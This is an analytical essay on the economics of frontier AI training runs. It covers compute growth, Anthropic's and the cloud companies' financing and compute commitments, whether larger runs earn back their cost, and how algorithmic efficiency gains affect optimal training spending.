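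Epoch AI's 2024 study did best, by extending the trend in compute. It started from runs of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 and assumed growth of 4-fold a year, which gives 9 × 10^26 in September 2026, close to the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for Astra. Given the uncertainty about Astra, a match this close is partly luck, but it is a reason to take seriously the study's figure of 2 × 10^29 for 2030. At the prices assumed above, renting that much computing in 2030 would cost about $50 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again argued that growth can continue to the end of the decade, and named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for it to stop.

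### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's research institute gave a much larger estimate of about $900 billion for the hardware to train one AGI-level model, as reported in Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026) ("Deutsche Bank: the age of superintelligence may arrive in 2030, but returns on AI investment do not depend on achieving AGI"). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The bank assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and be completed in four months on Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. This would take about 7.8 million chips and 26 gigawatts of power.

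The $900 billion is the cost of buying the plant. It works out at $35 billion a gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion, so it is reasonable. The bank expects that if technology keeps improving, the hardware will cost $200 billion by 2030 and a single run about $20 billion, a tenth as much. At the same ratio, a run on the 2026 version would cost $90 billion.

The bank's figure of 10^30 FLOP is more doubtful than the prices. For the run to finish in four months, each chip would have to average 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP a second, nearly five times the 16-bit peak of a Blackwell chip. The bank was probably counting operations on 4-bit numbers, so its total is not directly comparable with estimates based on 16-bit speeds. No one knows how much training compute AGI requires, either. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has already reached AGI, and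 Astra used about a thousandth of the compute in the bank's estimate.

The bank's $20 billion run is more useful than its $900 billion headline. The largest run would reach $20 billion during 2030 if costs grew 2.4-fold a year from either starting cost for Astra. That would continue the long-run trend. At today's prices, $200 billion would buy about 5 gigawatts of hardware, close to the most that Epoch AI thought one campus could have by 2030. But the equipment may be harder to get than the bank's prices imply. Some electrical transformers now take up to three years to arrive, compared with the two years Epoch AI reported in 2024.

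## Who could pay for such a run, and where might the money run out?

The $20 billion run that Deutsche Bank expects around 2030 would cost about a quarter of what Anthropic raised in a single share sale in November 2026. Paying for the data centres is much harder, because building the 4.3 gigawatts of capacity needed for a $10 billion, 100-day run would cost roughly $160 billion. That money can come from developers' revenue, from new shares, from the cash flow of the cloud companies they rent from, or from lenders.

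### Revenue and shares

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly everything it spends, including training. According to Sacra, a company that researches private technology firms, Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, on revenue of about $33 billion. After paying for training runs in those months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. An additional $10 billion run would have cost more than that $6.6 billion.

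Share sales have raised far more. Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May. Its stock-market debut in November then raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That cash and the IPO proceeds come to about $200 billion, enough for twenty $10 billion runs if Anthropic had no other bills. Investors would probably have bought more. The shares rose 17% on their first day, when US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

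### The cloud companies' cash

Cloud companies have paid for much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Until recently they could pay for it from operating cash flow, the money a business takes in from customers after paying its running costs. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex), mostly on data centres and chips, was growing 70% a year, and their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

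*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) found that five Big Tech companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of the year, more than the $542.9 billion they took in from operations. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. They cut share buybacks by 83% to save cash.

Two of the companies crossed over well before their own trends implied.

| Company | When Epoch AI's trends had capex passing cash flow | Third quarter of 2026 |
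|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Capex higher |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | Capex higher, for the second quarter running |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Capex higher |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Cash flow higher by $18.6 billion |

Results from one or two quarters can mislead, and a European fine and a large inventory bill also reduced Alphabet's cash flow. But the companies plan to keep increasing their spending. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts 2026 capex for the four companies in the table at $720–740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

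If the five companies' capex and cash flow both kept growing at Epoch AI's rates, they would need about $370 billion in outside funding in 2027. Arete Research, a London firm, projects a gap of $600 billion (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Those sums are large, but Alphabet alone raised $41 billion from new shares and debt in the third quarter, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

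Shareholders have started to react. Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported a quarter of negative free cash flow, although its revenue had beaten forecasts and it still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But all five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI analysed them, because accounting spreads the cost of a data centre over its life. Ehsan quotes a JPMorgan specialist who thinks investors care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. If that is right, pressure from shareholders will grow as depreciation on the equipment starts to reduce earnings.

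### Borrowing with a supplier's guarantee

A developer can also borrow, but lenders usually want a long record of steady income or security that keeps its value. Anthropic has a short record, and AI chips lose value quickly. Suppliers have got round this by guaranteeing part of the debt. Epoch AI traced how this worked for a $34.5 billion loan that paid for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips:

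1. Anthropic committed to lease the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up only for this deal, agreed to borrow the money and buy the chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lenders.
3. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the loan never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loan.
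5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. If the lenders with a guarantee are still short after a sale, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt has three layers, or tranches, with different interest rates.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
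| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders in the junior tranche charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as the most the guarantee could be worth, because part of the difference reflects that senior lenders are repaid first.

Because Anthropic leases the chips, it doesn't have to raise the money to buy them. If the rent repays the whole loan in equal yearly amounts, at an average interest rate of about 6%, Anthropic pays about $8.2 billion a year. A 100-day run on all the chips would cost $2.2 billion in rent, plus the cost of buildings and power. But Anthropic must pay rent for five years, about $41 billion in total, even if it no longer needs the chips.

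The data centres have similar financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75%, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can pay its chip rent with up to $42 billion of IOUs instead of cash. The IOUs carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

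### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion. They differ mainly because they count different contracts on different dates.

The $518 billion comes from a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, which Reuters saw in September. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) breaks it down by supplier: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $414 billion, or 80% of the total, the same share that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing.

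Reports on Anthropic's public filing give several more totals for its compute spending. The total in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) includes an estimate for TPUs that Anthropic expects to use from 2028. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its own table of commitments, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) adds chip leases to cloud contracts. The newest total is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

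| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Deals with six suppliers, including the cancellable xAI deal at its maximum | Almazora |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion estimated for TPUs in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
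| About $832 billion | Purchases and leases at the end of June ($587 billion), plus $245 billion added later; some of this overlaps | Global Data Center Hub |
| $901 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the November amendment, running to 2045 | EconoTimes |

At least $441 billion, or 70% of the $630 billion, cannot be cancelled, according to Tully. A separate count gives $437 billion, made up of Broadcom's $161 billion and $276 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The $276 billion comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and includes an amendment that raised the minimums. The non-cancellable part of the $901 billion is probably larger, since that total includes many more leases, but none of these sources gives a figure for it.

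The timing of Anthropic's obligations matters more than their total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Its $200 billion of cash makes that manageable. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the obligations average about $117 billion a year, so revenue has to keep growing.

Customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn points out that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that at the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. If Anthropic still plans this way, even its pessimistic case has revenue well above today's.

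### Are suppliers financing their own customers?

To some extent, chip and cloud suppliers fund the AI companies that buy from them, which leads critics to say that the demand for chips is partly fake. Cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to the funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and supply it with more than $20 billion of computing. If customers pay suppliers with the suppliers' own money, those sales are weak evidence of what anyone else will pay for AI.

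This objection applies to only part of the money. Forlini puts potential financing at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total, $77 billion, is about a fifth of the $392 billion Anthropic has committed to paying the three companies. AMD's shareholding would be worth at most a quarter of its expected sales. Most of the money therefore has to come from customers and outside investors. So far Anthropic's customers have paid enough, with third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times the company's computing bill by Sacra's figures, though some of that revenue came from the suppliers themselves.

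The financing terms also differ. Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity is involved, which is closer to what the critics describe. Broadcom's 9% is more than outside lenders charged for the riskiest part of the chip loan, so Broadcom is not offering especially generous terms.

A better reason to worry is that a single event could cause suppliers several losses at once. If demand for AI fell and Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a large customer, hold IOUs of doubtful value and have to honour its guarantee. The second-hand price of the chips would probably be low by then too, making the guarantee more expensive. Supplier financing lets developers grow faster in good times, but makes a sudden stop more likely if revenue disappoints.

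### How close is a funding limit?

The timing of the Anthropic deals is Epoch AI's best evidence that financing is not the immediate limit. Lenders arranged much of the nearly $50 billion when Anthropic had annualised revenue of only about $9 billion, and they supplied $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's guarantee. The record share sale, which came after Epoch AI published this view, also supports it.

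The guarantees may not scale as easily. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. At the first deal's prices, that would take roughly $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in that deal, it would be liable for about $580 billion, more than the five big cloud companies took in from operations in nine months. The liability would shrink as developers paid off the early leases, but lenders seem unlikely to trust one company's promise for that much.

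Losing the guarantee alone would add little to the cost. If the entire $34.5 billion had been borrowed at 8.5%, Anthropic's yearly payment would have risen from $8.2 billion to about $8.8 billion. It is unclear how much unguaranteed debt lenders would accept at that rate. They have been willing to lend $4.5 billion, but a $100 billion run lasting 100 days would need $1.6 trillion of data centres.

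Comparison with the dot-com boom is mildly reassuring. Weidensteiner and Balz (2026), in *The AI boom and its risks*, expect US investment in IT equipment and software to be about 50% higher in 2026 than in 2022. At the same stage of the dot-com boom, it had risen by 120%. But current spending is far more concentrated in a few companies, so a decision by two or three of them to cut back would matter more.

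Physical shortages are still slowing some of the spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion, according to Fitzgerald, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft does not appear to be short of money, since it expects to spend over $50 billion in the following quarter, up from $39 billion.

A tighter limit may come from the size of the whole industry. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry does.

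For computing to keep growing fourfold a year from then on, AI capex would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year, even with chips improving at their current rate. You expects AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Two years of 2.7-fold growth would bring it to more than $7 trillion. He concludes that this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

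This argument estimates when developers' total computing might reach a limit, but a single run could keep growing for longer. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and trained Astra on the equivalent of about 250,000, or 15% of that. The company had more chips by the time of the run, so the true share was lower. OpenAI could give a single run a larger share even if its total computing stopped growing, but whether it would want to depends on what the larger model would earn.

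### Would a larger run earn back its cost?

A run earns back its cost if:

Gross margin × yearly revenue from the model × years in use ≥ cost of the run

The gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. The table assumes a 60% margin and one year of use before a newer model takes over. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 imply an 85% margin, with serving costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. But his figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure is more than the $8.9 billion reported elsewhere for all of Anthropic's computing, so 60% is a safer assumption. The third column multiplies the cost by 2.2, the median from Cottier and colleagues, to include experiments and failed runs.

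| Cost of the final run | Revenue needed to cover the run | Revenue needed to cover all computing for development | Development figure as a share of Anthropic's current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.7 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | $17 billion | $37 billion | 54% |
| $100 billion | $167 billion | $367 billion | 540% |

A $1 billion run would easily recover its cost. Leaving out staff costs, a $10 billion run would do so if the model brought in about half of Anthropic's current annual revenue. A $100 billion run would need $367 billion, which is more than Anthropic brings in today. For a model released in spring 2030, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 50% a year for four years to reach that amount. It grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

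The annual revenue needed depends much more on how long the model stays in use than on the interest rate. Borrowing the cost of a run for a year at 9% raises the revenue needed by 9%. If a rival's model makes the developer's model obsolete after six months instead of twelve, the developer has to earn the same amount in half the time. With an 80% margin and two years of use, the $100 billion run would need only $63 billion a year, or $138 billion including development costs.

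But the table counts all of the new model's revenue, including sales that a cheaper model would have made anyway. If a developer chooses a $100 billion run over a $10 billion run, the larger model has to bring in $150 billion more revenue than the smaller one would to recover the additional $90 billion, assuming a 60% margin and one year of use. At the same price per unit of compute, the larger run gets ten times as much compute, which reduces the removable error by about 11% if α is 0.05. A return limit is most likely to appear here, because customers may not pay an extra $150 billion a year for that improvement.

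Competition could push developers past that point. Suppose a company has revenue of $300 billion a year at a 60% gross margin and expects to lose half its customers if a rival trains the better model. Losing them would cost it $90 billion a year in gross profit, so the additional $90 billion for the larger run would pay for itself in a year even if it brought in no new customers. If every developer reasoned this way, each would spend the additional $90 billion and none would gain customers. Their profits would fall, and investors might stop funding the runs.

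## Do better algorithms make larger runs unnecessary?

A developer that can't justify a $100 billion run might get an equally good model later for $10 billion, because training methods keep improving. But better methods also let each dollar of computing produce a better model, which is a reason to buy more computing. The leading developers have increased their spending on runs as efficiency has improved. Companies content to match an older model have done so for far less.

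### Measuring efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a method saves. If a new method reaches a given loss with a quarter of the compute an old one needed, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. A run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the gain since a base year. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP that uses methods four times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

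Almost nobody trains an old design at today's scale, so researchers have to infer how much compute it would have needed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this statistically. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on standard text collections, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training tokens count for more each year:

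Effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

Effective tokens = D × e^(d × years)

N and D are the actual numbers, and a and d are the growth rates estimated from the fit. Because compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the rate a + d. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

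The trend implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold when extended from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, and they credited it with 60–95% of the improvement in the models. Because newer models also tended to be larger, the effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate statistically.

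Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold.

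They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for models of 2023, they put the total gain at 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6.

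Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, covered more recent years. They trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain.

| Estimate | Period | Training compute | Total gain | Gain per year |
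|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | Trend across models of all sizes | 22,000-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 10^16 FLOP | About 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10^19 FLOP | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |

The two rows for Gundlach and colleagues describe the same methods over the same years. From one row to the other, the gain from those methods grows about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If that holds generally, a developer that stops enlarging its runs also loses part of the benefit of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues add that the developer may miss some of these methods, because a method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable in small experiments.

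The extrapolation is long, though, because the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs scale. Most of the dependence on scale comes from the switch to transformers, which the industry has already made. The later improvements tested helped small and large models about equally, so the record since 2017 is weaker evidence that progress would stall without larger runs.

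Patel and Han have a different reason for thinking that methods and scale go together. In their view, much research on model design has mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models grow. Measuring the compute saved at a fixed small scale misses this benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good. If so, their 12-fold gain overstates the benefit of better data for the largest runs.

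The choice of baseline can change the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the mixture of experts gives the same twofold efficiency gain at every size.

Developers' own figures may have a similar problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how he thinks developers calculate them. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. According to its scaling curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But part of that gain may exist only at the larger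 scale. To check, the company would have to train a model with the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant scale is only 2.5-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual assumption that capability is efficiency multiplied by compute. It gives an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would increase the demand for large runs.

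### How much of OpenAI's progress in 2026 came from larger runs?

The newest evidence on efficiency is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki published it to argue that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards, even though the record shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The company measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it had kept out of training. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

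Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record, with loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures"), METR now says that the decline became four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

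The scaling law gives a sense of what that requires:

Yearly fall in loss ≈ α × removable error × ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If α and the removable error stay about the same, loss can fall seven times faster only if the logarithm of effective compute rises seven times faster. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow 2^7 = 128-fold a year, or 38-fold over nine months. METR's wider range gives a yearly figure between 16-fold and about 1,000-fold.

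OpenAI may have got much of this by training larger models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the company's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about 45 times GPT-4's. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2's base model with about as much compute as GPT-4, it made that entire increase within about a year, and the extra compute alone would exceed the 38-fold increase.

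OpenAI's methods surely improved during those three years too. A flat loss suggests the company used the improvements to train smaller and cheaper base models of the same quality. If so, GPT-5.2 used less compute than GPT-4, and the later jump in physical compute was more than 45-fold.

The most convincing account so far of what happened comes from a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 left time for one or more larger runs, using computing power that OpenAI had built up but not yet used for pretraining. On this account, 2026 was a year of catching up in both methods and scale, so its pace is a poor guide to how fast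 either will improve next.

Anthropic's record supports this. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. But if Anthropic's loss had no long pause, OpenAI's flat years explain much of its sevenfold speedup.

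OpenAI's measurements also have weaknesses. The company changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov found little sign of this problem in the 19 openly available models studied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Their results hardly changed when he used web text instead of code.

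Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training FLOP instead of release dates, which would answer most of this question. If GPT-6.2 lay on the same curve as GPT-4, larger runs would explain the whole improvement, but if it lay far below, the distance would measure the gain from better methods.

#### Progress that loss does not show

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a good deal of progress, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply without a matching jump in two capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long answers.

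Ivanov estimated how much open models released between January 2025 and July 2026 improved for reasons other than better base models. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35–75%) did not depend on a better base model. Open models could therefore have kept improving at roughly half the speed without larger or better pretraining runs, though developers would still have needed compute for reinforcement learning.

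### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a developer training a capable model with fewer resources. In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.576 million, which made many people doubt that AI companies needed to spend billions of dollars. On 27 January 2025, after the company had released a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value.

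The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing that in 2.788 million chip-hours requires running DeepSeek's H800 chips at 33% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary utilisation. The chip-hours also include a small amount of training after pretraining.

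The published figure covers only the rental cost of the final run. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $82 million to buy at $40,000 each installed, or 15 times the published figure. With experiments and failed runs included, the multipliers from Cottier and colleagues would put the project's total computing cost between $7 million and $22 million. That excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning for the reasoning model.

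The saving was real but not far from the existing trend. V3 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4, which had finished pretraining 28 months earlier. At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about tenfold in that time. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek's true gain was more than sixfold. That January, Dario Amodei argued that leading developers were already making such gains, and that they put the savings into training better models because those are worth so much.

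Spending kept rising afterwards. Seven months after V3, xAI released Grok 4, which took 88 times as many chip-hours to train and cost about $490 million at rental prices. GPT-6 Astra's rental cost was about twice that. OpenAI's total spending on computing more than doubled in 2025, and the company committed to roughly tripling it in 2026.

DeepSeek's methods may not have caused any of this. Because data centres take so long to build, developers had committed to much of the 2025 spending before they saw V3. By 2026 they had had time to change their plans, but they signed larger contracts. The prediction that cheap training would soon make large budgets pointless was therefore wrong, though we can't tell from this whether spending would have been higher or lower without the efficiency gains.

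### When efficiency raises the best level of spending

A simple model separates the possibilities. A developer chooses how much compute, C, to buy at a price p. Its methods have efficiency A (not the constant A in the scaling law), so it gets effective compute of AC. If V is what the resulting model is worth to the developer, it maximises:

V(AC) − pC

Suppose first that value grows as a power of effective compute, V = k(AC)^b, where k is a constant and b is between 0 and 1. The developer should buy compute until one more unit adds exactly its price in value:

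k × b × A^b × C^(b−1) = p

Solving for C and multiplying by p gives the best level of spending:

pC = (k × b)^(1/(1−b)) × (A ÷ p)^(b/(1−b))

Spending therefore rises in proportion to A^(b/(1−b)). If b is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so doubling efficiency doubles spending. Cheaper chips have the same effect as better methods, because spending depends on A and p only through their ratio.

Now suppose that value is logarithmic, V = k × ln(AC). One more unit of compute adds k ÷ C, so the developer stops when pC = k. Spending, pC, no longer depends on efficiency, A, so when algorithms improve, the developer spends the same amount as before and gets a better model.

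If the developer needs only a fixed level of performance, AC has to reach some number Q, and exceeding Q adds no value. The developer then spends pQ ÷ A, so doubling efficiency, A, halves the cost.

| How value depends on effective compute | Spending if efficiency doubles | Spending if efficiency rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Power, b = 0.75 | 8 times as much | 1,000 times |
| Power, b = 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
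| Power, b = 0.25 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| Logarithmic | No change | No change |
| In proportion to the fall in loss, α = 0.05 | 3% less | 10% less |
| Fixed level is enough | Half | A tenth |

The row for loss follows from the scaling law, under which each tenfold increase in effective compute reduces loss by slightly less than the one before. If customers paid in proportion to the fall in loss, better methods would lead developers to spend slightly less.

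In all the smooth cases, spending should rise with efficiency if each doubling of effective compute is worth more dollars than the last, and fall if it is worth less. Which is true depends on what customers will pay, and the scaling law doesn't measure that.

The model leaves out Gundlach and colleagues' finding that efficiency gains depend on scale. Suppose a method's advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, a slightly slower rise than in their extrapolation. With b = 0.5, doubling efficiency at a given scale would then raise the best level of spending 2.7-fold instead of twofold. If efficiency gains do depend on scale, they are an even stronger reason to train larger models.

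The model also leaves out the cost of finding better methods. Developers find them by running experiments, mostly on the same kind of chips they use for final training runs. Since final runs use only a small part of research compute, a company could shrink its largest run and still need just as many chips.

### Which case fits the evidence?

Spending on the largest runs has grown about 3-fold a year since 2020. Over the same period, methods improved perhaps 2.1-fold to 3-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year. If those improvements were the only reason for the extra spending, b would be between 0.4 and 0.5. But spending also grew because ChatGPT showed that people would pay for language models, which raised the value of every run, and because investors became willing to supply far more money. The true b is therefore probably lower.

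The latest record runs also suggest a lower b. From Grok 4 to Astra, the rental cost of the largest run grew about 1.8-fold a year, which gives a b of about 0.3 by the same calculation, or less if OpenAI's methods improved unusually fast in 2026. With a b of 0.3, ten times the effective compute doubles a model's value, and doubling efficiency raises the best level of spending by 35%. Two models from different companies are weak evidence, but they don't rule out the logarithmic case.

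Revenue is better evidence that more capable models are worth more. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025, while its computing bill was less than three times as high. If better models caused most of that growth, each doubling of effective compute has been worth more dollars than the one before, as happens whenever b is positive. But some of the growth came from customers finding new uses for existing models, and some may have come from customers switching from rivals.

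When developers win sales from one another, better algorithms may not change how much they spend. If customers buy the best model, a developer's revenue depends on how its effective compute compares with its rivals'. A method that all developers adopt raises everyone's A by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. It gives no developer a reason to spend more, and any developer that spent less would risk falling behind. DeepSeek published its methods, so its rivals could adopt them within months.

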